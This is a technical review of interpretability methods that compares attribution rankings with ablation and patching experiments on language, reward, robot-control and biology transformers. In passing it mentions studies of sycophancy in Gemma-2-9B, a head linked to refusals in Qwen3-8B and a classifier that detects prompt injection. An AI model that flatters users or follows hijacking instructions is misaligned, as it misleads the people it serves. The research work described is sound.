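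The same paper has a good example of this last problem, from GPT-2 small. The task is to complete "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to" with "Alice", the name that occurs once. Wang and colleagues had mapped a circuit of 26 heads for it in 2023 using path patching. Chen and colleagues traced credit backwards from heads in that circuit to the heads that feed them, and repeated the calculation on control prompts in which no name occurs twice. Four heads in the circuit lower the score of the repeated name. The table gives the share of their credit that went to some of the heads upstream:

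| Upstream head | Role in the known circuit | Share on task prompts | Share on control prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | detects the repeated name | 4.39% | 0.21% |
| 5.5 | detects the repeated name | 3.01% | 0.25% |
| 0.11 | none | 13.86% | 14.40% |
| 0.1 | detects the repeated name | 10.82% | 14.65% |
| 1.8 | none | 6.15% | 7.71% |

The heads in layer 0 receive the most credit, and they receive about as much when the task is absent. Chen and colleagues suggest that these heads act like a bias term, a constant that a layer adds whatever the input, as C does in the example circuit. Head 1.8, outside layer 0, behaves the same way. This pattern doesn't prove that the layer-0 heads are dispensable, because the researchers compared prompts here and didn't ablate anything.

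Matched control prompts separated heads 3.0 and 5.5 from heads with three times their credit, but such prompts aren't always available. Chen and colleagues had no suitable control for a second task, in which GPT-2 must complete a span of years with a later year, and layer-0 components filled the top of nearly every ranking. The component groups that earlier work had identified were around tenth place in most rankings, and rose to between second and fourth only when the researchers manually excluded layer 0.

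The whole-model attribution graphs described in the previous section were also compared with ablation on 20 prompts. Each feature was ablated in turn, and the change in the model's output probabilities was measured. Influence summed over all routes tracked the size of this change best, followed by the feature's direct edge to the output and then its activation. All three comparisons used the same features and ablations, so the difference must come from the score. One feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the change in the second feature when the first was ablated.

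Part of that agreement comes from the ablation method. To avoid counting a feature's effect twice, the researchers fixed the outputs of the MLP layers in a short range after the feature, which also blocks most knock-on effects inside that range. With attention patterns frozen as well, an ablation is almost bound to confirm a direct connection between two features, because the graph and the experiment use the same linear weights. Only effects that pass through intermediate features really test the graph, and its predictions got steadily worse further from the ablated feature. Even when the graph ranked features correctly, setting them to zero often didn't change the model's prediction, and the researchers had to push them to negative multiples of their original values.

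### Ablating everything outside the top of the ranking

A different kind of check treats the top of the ranking as a set. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, scored individual MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B on subject-verb agreement. They kept the highest-scoring neurons, set the others to their average activations, and measured how much of the preference for the right verb survived. They also did the reverse, ablating the chosen neurons and keeping the rest. If m is the preference for the right verb, then

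faithfulness = (m with only the circuit intact − m with everything ablated) / (m in the full model − m with everything ablated)

Completeness uses the same formula, with m measured when only the circuit is ablated. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. A circuit of about 200 neurons came close to both values on sentence pairs that the researchers had not used for scoring.

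The choice of score mattered here too. RelP needed fewer neurons than integrated gradients to do equally well, and it took one backward pass instead of ten. It multiplies the change in a neuron's activation by a gradient from a simplified backward pass, which treats attention weights, normalisation denominators and part of each neuron's nonlinearity as constants. Circuits of single neurons were about a hundred times smaller than circuits built from the coordinates of the MLP layer's output, so the choice of unit mattered even more than the score.

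This result shows that the 200 neurons are together necessary and, given average activity elsewhere, together sufficient. It is less useful for finding bottlenecks, because it doesn't show that any one neuron is necessary. In the earlier example, a later component needs only one of two copies, B₁ and B₂. The pair would pass both tests, even though removing either copy alone has no effect.

Arora and colleagues looked at smaller groups in a case study of the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Of 257 neurons with high attribution scores, they picked 23 with clear descriptions and sorted them into six clusters, such as "Texas", "capital" and "say Austin". They then multiplied each cluster's activations by a chosen factor between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for every cluster except "state", even though that cluster's neurons had passed the same attribution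 threshold and the range of factors allowed much stronger changes than ablation. In contrast, changing a single neuron in the "say a capital" cluster switched the top answer from the capital to the state in more than half of 50 such questions.

### Attribution patching against activation patching

Attribution patching estimates the effects that activation patching measures, so we can check the estimates by comparing the two. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) makes this comparison for the heads of Llama-3.1-70B. The Pearson correlation between estimated and measured effects was 0.983, but the rank correlation was 0.60. The two methods shared 19 of their top 20 heads and 91% of their top 150.

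These figures are consistent if most heads have very little effect. A few large effects dominate a Pearson correlation, and the estimate gets those right. Spearman's correlation gives equal weight to every head's rank, including those of the many heads with effects near zero, where small errors can shuffle the order. A researcher who only wants a shortlist can ignore the Spearman correlation of 0.60, but it is a problem for anyone arguing that a head in the middle of the ranking matters more than its neighbour.

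*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares attribution patching with activation patching in two models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. The rank correlation between the two methods was 0.972 in GR00T N1.7 but only 0.097 in π0.5, which is indistinguishable from zero. The Pearson correlation in π0.5 was also low (0.089). The paper concludes that attribution patching's linear approximation fails in π0.5. A researcher who used only attribution patching on that model could not have detected the failure from the scores.

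Attribution and interventions can also agree in a looser sense than correlation, by peaking at similar layers. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) studies how Qwen3-4B chooses between smaller rewards soon and larger ones later. Activation patching on 71 pairs of prompts had its largest effects at the attention layer in layer 24 and the MLPs in layers 35 and 31. Gradient-based attribution, on a separate set of prompts, peaked at layer 24 and again between layers 31 and 35. Because the prompts were different, the match is less likely to be a quirk of one dataset. But only the peaks match, at the level of whole layers in a single model, and this doesn't show which heads in layer 24 are responsible.

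### Reward models, where the rankings came apart

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) reports the most striking disagreement. A reward model gives an answer to a prompt a single score, which developers use to train a language model. The score is a projection of the final residual stream onto one direction, so the equivalent of direct logit attribution is to project each component's output onto that direction. Nadaf compared this attribution with activation patching for all 64 attention and MLP layers in each of two models. To patch a layer, Nadaf ran the model on the preferred answer of a pair and replaced that layer's activations with those from the rejected answer.

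| Reward model | Helpfulness | Correctness | Safety | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | −0.445 | −0.255 | −0.067 | −0.256 |
| ArmoRM | −0.282 | +0.125 | +0.075 | −0.027 |

The entries are rank correlations between the sizes of the two measures. Four of the six are negative, three of them statistically significant. On the Skywork helpfulness pair, attribution ranked the last three MLP layers highest, with scores of 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91. Patching ranked the first MLP layer (30.31), the second MLP layer (11.53) and the first attention layer (6.09) highest, and showed almost no effect for the late MLPs.

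Each correlation comes from a single pair of answers. Patching all 64 layers took about half an hour per pair, while attribution took ten seconds, so Nadaf ran attribution on up to 200 pairs per category but patched only the first pair in each. The attribution pattern is stable, with the last MLP layer among the top ten components in at least 192 of 200 pairs for each of these categories in both models. It is not yet known whether the patching pattern is also stable across pairs.

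Nadaf explains the disagreement by redundancy, arguing that parallel routes make up for a late MLP, while nothing downstream can recover what an early layer provided. This can't be right for the last MLP, because only the final normalisation comes between it and the reward, so no later component can compensate.

Two other explanations for its near-zero effect are likelier. The layer may write almost the same thing for both answers, which would make it another constant like C. Or the patch may have missed the last token, where the model computes its reward. The two answers usually differ in length, and the software copies activations position by position up to the end of the shorter sequence. If the preferred answer is longer, its last token keeps its own activations. Patching the last MLP then can't change the reward, and patching the MLPs just before it can do so only through the few attention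 layers that remain. If the preferred answer is shorter, its last token receives an activation from the middle of the rejected answer.

Large effects in early layers are also hard to interpret. If we replaced the first layer's entire output for the preferred answer with its output for a rejected answer of equal length, the rest of the network would process the rejected answer. The reward would then change by exactly the difference between the two answers' rewards, wherever the network computes the preference. A large effect would show only that the reward depends on the text.

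Patching only the first MLP layer mixes the two answers. The token vectors and the first attention layer's output still come from the preferred answer, so each position combines one word's embedding with an MLP output computed for another word. Cleanly swapping one answer for the other should change the reward by about that pair's reward gap, which averages 6.4 for Skywork's helpfulness pairs, but the patch changed it by 30.31. Unless this pair's gap was nearly five times the average, the size of the change suggests that the model was responding to a garbled mixture that matched neither answer.

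Closely matched prompts would prevent this, but two full answers to a question can differ at every position. A fairer comparison would use many more pairs, with the two texts in each pair equal in length and differing by a word or two. The comparison is harder still for ArmoRM, which combines 19 quality scores using weights that depend on the prompt. The attribution uses the plain average of the 19 directions, which the model may not use on any prompt.

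Nadaf's advice to use attribution for exploration and patching for causal claims is sound. But these correlations are weak evidence that the late MLPs are relays, because the patching results are at least as doubtful as the attribution results.

### Small effects and missing controls

Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) ablated top-ranked heads, six at a time, in a classifier that detects prompt injection (text written to hijack a language model's instructions). They scored each head by multiplying its projection onto the classifier's decision by its share of the residual stream. On 30,000 test prompts, about a third of them attacks, F1 (a combined measure of missed attacks and false alarms) fell by 0.007 to 0.015, depending on how they chose the heads.

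For heads ranked on correctly detected attacks, the combined score found a more damaging set than the projection alone, with a fall of 0.014 against 0.009. For heads ranked on correctly passed harmless prompts, the combined score found the less damaging set, with a fall of 0.009 against 0.015. Bouger and colleagues read the results as confirming a causal role, and suggest that the damage was small because other parts of the network compensate. Both may be true, but they don't report the effect of removing six random heads, so it's hard to judge whether 0.014 is large or small.

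A random control can completely change the conclusion, as it did in Kendiukhov's (2026) *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*. The paper studies Geneformer, a transformer trained on records of which genes are active in individual cells. Biologists hope to use its attention patterns to learn which genes regulate which others. Kendiukhov ranked the model's 324 heads by how well their attention recovers regulatory links from a reference database, then zeroed heads and measured how well the model's attention predicts which genes respond when an experimenter suppresses another gene. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a responding gene gets a higher score than a non-responding one.

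The intact model scored 0.704. Zeroing the 20 heads ranked as most regulatory lowered the score to 0.703, and zeroing the top 50 lowered it to 0.701, but neither drop was significant. Zeroing 20 random heads lowered it further, to 0.697, a small but highly significant drop.

This ranking scores heads by their resemblance to outside knowledge, so it's closer to a probe than to the output attribution scores in the previous section. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) reports a similar mismatch for another attention-based score, in a transformer that makes predictions from tables. Two heads in the model's first layer had equally concentrated attention, but only one had a large ablation effect, about five times that of any other head in any layer. An attention pattern shows where a head reads, and a head can read from very few places without writing anything the output needs.

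Kendiukhov concludes that the computation is spread redundantly over the whole network. The choice of endpoint offers a simpler explanation for at least some of the results. The baseline of 0.704 matches the paper's figure for attention at layer 13 of 18. If the ablation runs also used attention at layer 13, later components could not affect the score. That would explain why zeroing every head in layer 14 or removing the MLPs in layers 13 to 15 left the score at exactly 0.704, since a layer's MLP runs after its attention. Attention matches the regulatory database best in the late layers, so many of the top-ranked heads probably come too late to affect the score, whereas random heads come from every depth.

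Zeroing the top-ranked heads changed the model's own output 23 times as much as zeroing the same number of random heads. Kendiukhov included this comparison to check that the ablations had an effect, and it shows that they did. The top-ranked heads therefore matter more than random ones by this measure but less by another in the same experiment.

### Low scores for components with a real role

Researchers who intervene only on the top-ranked components can't discover the opposite error, a low score for an important component. Frank found a likely case while studying how Qwen3-8B refuses politically sensitive requests. Direct logit attribution, measured along the direction that separates refusing from answering, ranks head 17.17 only 292nd of 1,152. The head ranked 149th on a smaller first sample of prompts, so patching only the top hundred heads would have missed it in both cases.

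The head was included in the patching experiment because Frank first ran a second screen, which weakened one direction in a head's output and measured the effect on the model's probabilities. The head ranked sixth on this screen. Frank then swapped the activations of ten heads between 120 sensitive prompts and matched harmless ones, in both directions, and measured the probability the model assigned to a fixed answer. Head 17.17 had the strongest joint result of the ten. Replacing its activation on sensitive prompts closed 1.13% of the gap between the two prompt types (necessity), and inserting its sensitive activation into harmless prompts produced 0.34% of the gap (sufficiency).

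Those percentages are very small. A sign-flip test makes chance an unlikely explanation, but statistical significance doesn't make head 17.17 a bottleneck. It was also the strongest of only ten candidates, and the other 1,142 heads were not swapped. More interestingly, knocking out head 17.17 reduced the direct contributions of five of the six later heads that Frank tested. Direct logit attribution leaves this indirect effect out of the head's score, just as it leaves out S's indirect effect in the example circuit.

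The corresponding head in Phi-4-mini had a larger effect in the swaps, with 3.37% necessity and 3.31% sufficiency. Yet ablating it alone left refusals at 30 of 30, the same as before. This rules out a large effect on refusals but not a modest one, because a model that refused 90% of the time would still refuse all 30 prompts about 4% of the time. The head has a measurable influence inside the network but is not a bottleneck for refusal on these prompts. Whether it is a relay in the strict sense depends on whether another route carries the same information, which a count of refusals can't show.

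### What predicts agreement

The comparisons that report a rank correlation cover almost the whole range from strong agreement to mild reversal.

| Components | Score | Intervention | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, heads and MLP layers | size of the input to later components | removing that input | 0.72 to 0.96 |
| Features in attribution graphs | influence on a later feature | ablating the earlier feature | 0.72 |
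| GR00T N1.7 | attribution patching | activation patching | 0.97 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, heads | attribution patching | activation patching | 0.60 |
| π0.5 | attribution patching | activation patching | 0.10 |
| Skywork, attention and MLP layers | direct contribution to the reward | patching from another answer | −0.26 |
| ArmoRM, attention and MLP layers | direct contribution to the reward | patching from another answer | −0.03 |

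How well rankings agree with interventions clearly depends partly on the score. Agreement tends to be better when the score estimates the effect of the intervention used, and worse when the score covers only direct effects but the intervention measures total effects. The best evidence is the attribution-graph check, which compared several scores against identical ablations. RelP's advantage over integrated gradients also supports this. But a well-matched score doesn't guarantee good agreement, as π0.5 shows. The score and intervention were the same as for GR00T, and only the model differed.

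Layer depth affects some scores more than others. Direct attribution tends to give higher scores to late layers, which write straight into the final sum, while patching between very different texts tends to give higher scores to early layers, which everything later depends on. Pooling all the layers can therefore produce a negative correlation even if the two measures rank components similarly within each layer. Chen and colleagues avoided this by correlating within layers, though it made little difference for their score, since the pooled correlations ranged from 0.67 to 0.95. Nadaf's comparison has only two components per layer, so it can't be split in the same way, but correlating the late layers alone would be a useful check.

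Changing the endpoint or the type of intervention can reverse a result even when the score and the components stay the same. The endpoint did so in Geneformer. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) ranks heads by how much their direct contributions differ between two conditions, then tests the top heads in two ways, by zeroing them and by replacing their outputs with averages from the opposite condition. The paper notes that the replacement can change the model's response even when other components preserve it after ablation. Component A in the example circuit behaves this way because it is sufficient but not necessary. In TabPFN, the largest head ablation effect was at layer 0 while the patching effect peaked at layer 6, so an attribution score could not agree with both interventions.

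Redundancy is the most common explanation for ablations having less effect than expected, but it has the least direct evidence. Nadaf, Bouger and colleagues, and Kendiukhov all infer redundancy from these weak effects, so the inference isn't independent evidence of what caused them. Kendiukhov came closest to a proper test by zeroing up to 50 heads together, but the endpoint may lie upstream of many of those heads, in which case zeroing them could not affect it.

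Redundancy also shouldn't affect every score equally, because gradients can reflect a smooth backup like R but direct logit attribution can't. To find out how much redundancy contributes to the gap between scores and ablation effects in a real network, researchers would have to measure redundancy separately and check whether the gap grows with it. They could measure it, for instance, by comparing the damage from ablating components together with the sum of the damage from ablating each one alone.

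## Measuring the effect of ablating one component

The measured effect of ablating a head depends on where researchers intervene, what they substitute for the head's output, which prompts they run and what they measure. Two researchers can therefore ablate the same head in the same model and get very different effects without either making a mistake.

### The component and the token positions

An attention layer computes each head's output separately and places the outputs side by side in one long vector. It then multiplies this vector by a matrix, the output projection, and adds the result to the residual stream. To remove one head, a researcher has to zero its slice of the vector before the multiplication, because afterwards every coordinate mixes the outputs of all the heads.

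Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found existing code that zeroed the slice after the multiplication. Huang ran the faulty and correct versions on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, using a copying task in which the model sees four words, then the first three again, and should supply the fourth. The effects measured with the two versions were almost uncorrelated (0.057), and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. The bug is easy to miss because the faulty version also changes the model's output. Huang's code now includes automatic tests to check that the intervention zeroes the intended slice, leaves the others unchanged, and restores the original output when switched off.

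A head also runs at every token, and its role can differ between them. In "The keys to the cabinet", a head that carries the subject's number forward would write it at "cabinet", where the model predicts the verb. Ablating the head at that token alone tests this role. Ablating it at every token also removes whatever it wrote at "keys", so the result can't separate the two effects. But finding no effect at the last token doesn't rule out a role at an earlier one. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, for example, intervenes only at the final prompt token, so it can't detect the effect of what heads write at earlier tokens.

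### What replaces the activation

A transformer has no "off" value for a component, as *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out, so every ablation has to write something. Zero and the component's mean are the most common constants. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains the difference by splitting a head's output on a prompt into two parts:

output = average over a reference dataset + deviation from that average

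Zero ablation removes both the component's average output and its deviation from that average on a given prompt, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. Zeroing therefore shows what the network would do without the component, which is useful, for example, when deciding whether to prune it. Mean ablation tests whether the network's output depends on what the component computed about this particular prompt.

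The effect of mean ablation depends on the dataset used to compute the mean. Suppose we ablate S in the example circuit but take its mean only over prompts with x = 1. That mean is 1, so S keeps its normal value and y stays at 3, even though S is the bottleneck. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) explain in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that mean ablation deletes information that varies across the dataset and preserves information that is constant across it. The dataset should therefore include prompts with and without the feature under study.

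Resample ablation replaces the component's value with one it produces on another prompt, so the new value carries information about the wrong prompt. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, divide the damage from any replacement into deletion, the loss of information about the current prompt, and spoofing, the effect of whatever information the replacement inserts. Only deletion reflects what the component contributed. Spoofing can make the network treat the prompt as a different one. For example, take a model that names which of three sports an athlete plays. Ablating the whole model with means reduces its accuracy to 33%, which is chance, but ablating it with resampled values reduces it to 0%, because those values point to another sport. Spoofing can also create a combination of signals that never occurred in training, which may make later activations incoherent.

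To keep spoofing small, Li and Janson propose optimal ablation, which uses the constant that does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(output with the component set to a, original output)

L measures the distance between the two sets of predictions, and gradient descent searches for a*, starting from the mean. Any constant deletes everything the component computed about the prompt, so if another constant does more damage than a*, the extra damage must be spoofing. Li and Janson tried this on GPT-2 small with the Alice and Bob task from the previous section. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 33% as much as mean ablation and 18% as much as resampling. Most of the effect of zero-ablating a typical component on this task was therefore spoofing caused by the zero.

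Optimal ablation replaces a component's output with the constant that has the smallest effect. This makes it harder to conclude that the network needs the component and easier to conclude that it doesn't. If every prompt has the same answer, the best constant can contain that answer, as the mean can.

| Replacement | Question it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | What happens if the component disappears? | The network may never normally see this value |
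| Mean | Does its prompt-specific information matter? | Keeps whatever the reference prompts share |
| Value from another prompt | Does the difference between the prompts matter? | Inserts the other prompt's information |
| Optimal constant | How much damage can no constant avoid? | May understate the component's role |

### The replacements on the example circuit

This table shows how much of the example circuit's 1-point difference in y remains after each ablation. For the optimal constant, L is the squared error in y.

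| Component | Zero | Mean | Value from the other prompt | Optimal constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| R | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Zeroing C lowers y by 2 on both prompts, so the difference in y between them stays the same. Setting C to its mean of 2 changes nothing.

Zeroing A also leaves the difference at 1, because R compensates at x = 1 and A was already 0 at x = 0. Setting A to its mean of 0.5 cuts the difference to 0.5. At x = 1, R rises to 0.5 and y stays at 3, but at x = 0, A writes 0.5 instead of 0 and y rises from 2 to 2.5. Setting A to its value from the other prompt removes the difference entirely, because A then writes 1 at x = 0 and y is 3 on both prompts.

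So A can look dispensable, half responsible or indispensable, depending on the replacement. Zero is A's normal value on half the prompts, so the usual objection that a component rarely outputs zero doesn't apply here. A never takes the value 0.5. At x = 1, where A carries the signal, none of the four replacements changes y. All of the apparent damage comes from x = 0, where A has no signal to lose and the replacement inserts one.

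### How much the choice changes real results

In a 2026 test on Gemma-2-2B, zero and mean ablation of the same attention head had opposite effects. The researcher trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that extracts features from a layer's activations, and picked a feature that responds when a token appears for the second time. Zeroing the output of head 12.3 lowered the feature's activation by 57%, while replacing the output with its mean raised it by 7%. The researcher concluded that no single head drives the feature.

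That conclusion may be too strong. The mean came from the same test sequences, all of which contain a repeated token. If head 12.3 writes a similar "repeat" signal on each of them, the mean contains that signal, so mean ablation leaves it in place, as it did for S when we averaged only over x = 1. Ablating the head with a mean over matched sequences that have no repeated token would test this.

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, compared zero and mean ablation while studying sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users, in Gemma-2-9B. They measured each effect as a KL divergence, which grows as the ablated model's next-token probabilities move away from the original ones. Head 22.1 had the largest zero-ablation effect in its layer, but mean ablation had about three times that effect (the ratio of zero to mean was 0.30 to 0.36). This is evidence against the paper's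 description of 22.1 as a head for which an average could substitute. An average substitutes much better for heads 22.10 and 22.11, where zeroing had 7 to 12 times the effect of mean ablation. For one of the three kinds of sycophancy studied, head 22.1 had less than twice the effect of head 22.11 under zero ablation, but about thirty times its effect under mean ablation.

In many other experiments, the choice between zero and mean ablation hardly matters. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* ablated whole circuits of heads and MLP layers in five models, and the accuracy drops under the two methods had a correlation of 0.97. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated five heads that Llama-3.1-8B uses for grade-school maths problems, and performance fell by 41% under zero ablation and 36% under mean ablation.

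*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) helps to explain when zero and mean ablation agree. It compares the drops they cause in seven models and finds correlations of 0.99 or higher in five of them, 0.77 in Gemma and 0.54 in GPT-2. In those five models, the average activations are almost exactly zero, so the two ablations write nearly the same value. In GPT-2, the averages often aren't that close to zero. A researcher can check how close the averages are to zero before ablating anything.

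Different replacements can identify the same component as most important but give different estimates of how much it matters. *Beyond Importance* (2026) finds this for factual recall in GPT-2 small, where the first MLP layer ranks first under both zero and mean ablation, but the size of the measured contrast depends on the replacement. The choice also affects how well a ranking identifies backup heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranks heads in the same model by their single-ablation effects and tests the ranking against known backup heads. The AUROC is 0.75 with mean ablation but only 0.60 with zero ablation, which is close to the 0.5 expected by chance. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reports that gradient-based attribution methods that do well when evaluated by patching do much worse under zero ablation.

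The choice of replacement value matters more when many components are replaced at once. In *Through the Looking Glass*, zero, mean and resample ablation gave results within seven points of each other when used to remove the components that mattered for a prediction. Keeping only those components and replacing everything else preserved the prediction in 33% of cases with zeros but 3% with resampled values. The result for zeros is misleadingly high because they also deleted the components that lowered the predicted token's score.

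Zeroing a component can hide its effect. Suppose a component's average output lowers the correct token's logit by 1, while its deviation from that average on the current prompt raises the logit by 1. The two parts cancel, so zeroing the component leaves the logit unchanged. Mean ablation removes only the deviation, which lowers the logit by 1.

### Why faithfulness scores disagree

Miller and colleagues show how much such details can change a published result. They tested the 26-head circuit for the Alice and Bob task by ablating everything outside it and measuring how much of the intact model's logit difference survived. The originally published score was 87%, obtained by mean-ablating whole heads at all tokens except those specified by the circuit. Resampling instead of averaging gave lower scores, as did ablating at every token. Ablating individual connections rather than whole heads gave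 much higher scores, with a median well over 100%. Scores also rose with the number of prompts used to compute the means.

The score also depended on whether averaging came before or after division. The original 87% is the average logit difference after ablation divided by the average intact one. Calculating the percentage for each prompt and then averaging gave substantially higher scores, because prompts with an intact difference near zero can dominate that average. For example, if two prompts have intact differences of 4 and 0.1, and ablation changes them to 3 and 1, the ratio of the averages is 98%, but the average of the ratios (75% and 1,000%) is 538%.

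Miller and colleagues argue that part of the disagreement comes from how the task is defined. One of their test cases is a tiny transformer, compiled from a known program, that computes the share of characters so far that are the letter x. One connection in it supplies only the positions of the tokens, which are the same on every prompt. Zeroing the connection removes this information, but resampling puts it back unchanged. Whether the connection belongs to the circuit therefore depends on whether working out token positions is part of the task. Earlier researchers had tested three automatic circuit-finding methods that relied on resampling, but judged them against the circuit defined by zero ablation, and all three appeared to make mistakes. When judged against the circuit defined by resampling, all three could recover it perfectly.

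### Which prompts to use

An ablation can damage a behaviour only on prompts where the intact model shows it. Sahasrabudhe (2026), in *Marginals Before Conditionals*, trained a small transformer on a task in which a selector token picks out one of several possible answers. Before the model had learned to use the selector, zeroing any single head raised the loss by at most about 0.02 nats. Afterwards, zeroing any one of the four first-layer heads raised it by 3.1 to 3.7 nats, though Sahasrabudhe cautions that these figures may be too high because zeros are unusual inputs for the later layers. The small early effects don't show that the model could do the task without those heads, because it couldn't yet do the task.

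The prompts should also include both members of each matched pair, because an ablation may act on only one of them, as mean ablation of A does. They have to vary too, because repeating a run on the same prompt gives no information about other prompts. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* uses prompts made of repeated symbols, and three of its four ways of ordering the symbols always produce the same prompt for a given count, so the paper reports no prompt-sampling intervals for those three.

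### What to measure

The logit difference between the right answer and a specific wrong one is usually the best measure for a narrow behaviour, because it doesn't change when both logits rise or fall by the same amount. Loss, or the log-probability of the right answer, also reflects general damage to the model, so it is more useful for deciding whether a component matters at all than for deciding what it does.

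Huang's copying experiment illustrates the problem. Huang chose the five heads with the largest effects on one half of the prompts and tested them on the other half. Zeroing one of them lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 nats on average, which cuts its probability by about a third, compared with 0.029 nats for random heads. But the effect was not clearly specific to copying. It exceeded the same heads' effect on arithmetic by 0.139 nats (p = 0.078), and on a larger set of prompts the gap shrank to 0.056 (p = 0.274). Four of the five heads are in the first two layers, where the previous section found heads that seem to act like constants. Huang used only zero ablation, so some of the effect may come from removing a constant, as when we zero C. Mean ablation would help to separate that part from the rest.

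Accuracy is a coarser measure than log-probability. GPT-2 small gets 99.5% of the copying prompts right and none of the arithmetic ones. Its accuracy on arithmetic can't fall any further, and in the copying task the right word can lose a lot of probability and still rank first. Log-probability can show a change in both cases.

Some behaviours appear only in longer text. *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs* (2026) looks for components that matter for creativity by mean-ablating each one and scoring creativity on two benchmarks. It then repeats the ablations on factual questions, using deterministic decoding to avoid noise from random sampling. Generated text is closer to what users see, but one changed token can alter everything after it, and the scoring adds noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026) gives an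 idea of how many prompts are needed. When ratings have a standard deviation of 0.84 points, measuring their average to within 0.11 points takes 220 prompts, and measuring it to within 0.05 takes about 1,100.

### How to report an effect near zero

A well-measured null can still have several causes, but a badly measured one may not be a null at all. "Not significantly different from zero" describes both a tiny effect and a noisy experiment. To call an effect negligible, a researcher has to rule out effects large enough to matter. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, recommends choosing the smallest effect that would matter before seeing the data, and then testing whether the data exclude effects of that size in either direction. At the usual 5% level, this means checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the chosen range:

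interval = average effect ± 1.645 × s / √n

Here s is the standard deviation of the effect across prompts and n is the number of prompts. Suppose the intact logit difference is 4 and we decide that a change of less than 0.2 wouldn't matter. We ablate a head on 100 prompts and find an average drop of 0.05 with a standard deviation of 1. The interval runs from −0.11 to 0.21, which extends just past 0.2, so the result is unresolved. With the same average and standard deviation on 400 prompts, the interval would run from −0.03 to 0.13, and we could call the effect negligible.

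*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), a study of a sycophancy benchmark, lists one effect in its tables as a "confirmed null" because 196 items bound it within 4.5 percentage points of zero, and another as "unresolved" because the bound is 15.2 points. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) set its equivalence range at ±0.4 standard deviations before the run. The measured interval of −0.33 to 0.14 fell inside that range, so the paper reports only that any effect is smaller than 0.4 standard deviations.

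If nobody chose a range in advance, the researcher can still report the tightest one the data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) treats such ranges as exclusion bounds, which rule out larger effects without showing that the remaining ones are negligible. For each null result, it also gives the smallest effect the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting, about 2.8 standard errors. Judging by the width of the interval around 0.412, that threshold is an average effect of about 0.09 nats for Huang's 100 test prompts, so an experiment that noisy couldn't show that an effect of 0.03 nats is absent.

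These formulas assume that the prompts are independent. A thousand prompts built from fifteen templates contain less information than a thousand unrelated ones, so the researcher should estimate the error by resampling whole templates. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* similarly resamples related items together.

An average near zero can also hide large effects on individual prompts. If removing a head causes a drop of 2 logits on 5% of prompts and has no effect on the rest, the average drop is only 0.1 logits. Miller and colleagues found a wide spread even for the well-studied Alice and Bob circuit, where the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points. A report of a null result should therefore show the distribution across prompts, or at least the share of prompts on which the effect exceeds the chosen limit. It should also show the result for more than one replacement.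 *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) recommends varying the intervention in this way.

Finally, the experiment needs a positive control, which is a known effect that the test should detect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* points out that a measurement method tested only on cases with no effect should also be tested on a known loss, to check that it reports the right sign and a plausible size. For an ablation, this means using the same code, prompts and endpoint to ablate a component already known to matter. The endpoint is easy to overlook. Kendiukhov's check in Geneformer showed that the ablations changed the model's output, but the main results used an attention-based score that some of the ablations may have been unable to affect.

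A positive control with a large effect shows only that the test can detect large effects. To check whether it can detect an effect near the chosen limit, the researcher can weaken the known component instead of removing it, for example by moving its output a tenth of the way towards the replacement. The researcher can adjust the amount until the effect, measured on a separate, much larger set of prompts, is about as large as the limit. If the test misses this effect on the original prompts, a null result for another component on those prompts is weak evidence that the other component's effect is below the limit.

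## What a zero ablation effect can and cannot show

Suppose a head contributes 2 logits to the right answer's lead over a wrong one, as measured by direct logit attribution, but ablating the head leaves the lead unchanged. Many researchers would call this head a relay. The high score suggests that task information passes through it, and the zero effect suggests that the behaviour doesn't depend on it, so the network must have another route.

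With good measurements, this is a strong argument. Apart from normalisation, the final logits are the sum of what the components write. If ablating the head removes 2 logits and the lead doesn't fall, other components must have changed their contributions by 2 logits in total. The change could come from a backup that takes over the head's job, or from a component that normally counteracts the head and stops when the head is gone. Most published cases are weaker than this one, because the score comes from a single prompt, the experiment measures accuracy, or the replacement value leaves part of the signal in place.

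### Six explanations for the same two results

At least six explanations are consistent with a high score and an ablation effect of zero, and the component is a relay in the strict sense in only two of them.

| Explanation | Result that would tell it apart | Relay? |
|---|---|---|
| Constant contribution, such as C in the example circuit | The component writes the same thing on both matched prompts | No |
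| Duplicate route | No other component changes its output, but ablating the duplicates together does damage | Yes |
| Self-repair by a backup | A later component writes little in the ordinary run and more after the ablation | Yes |
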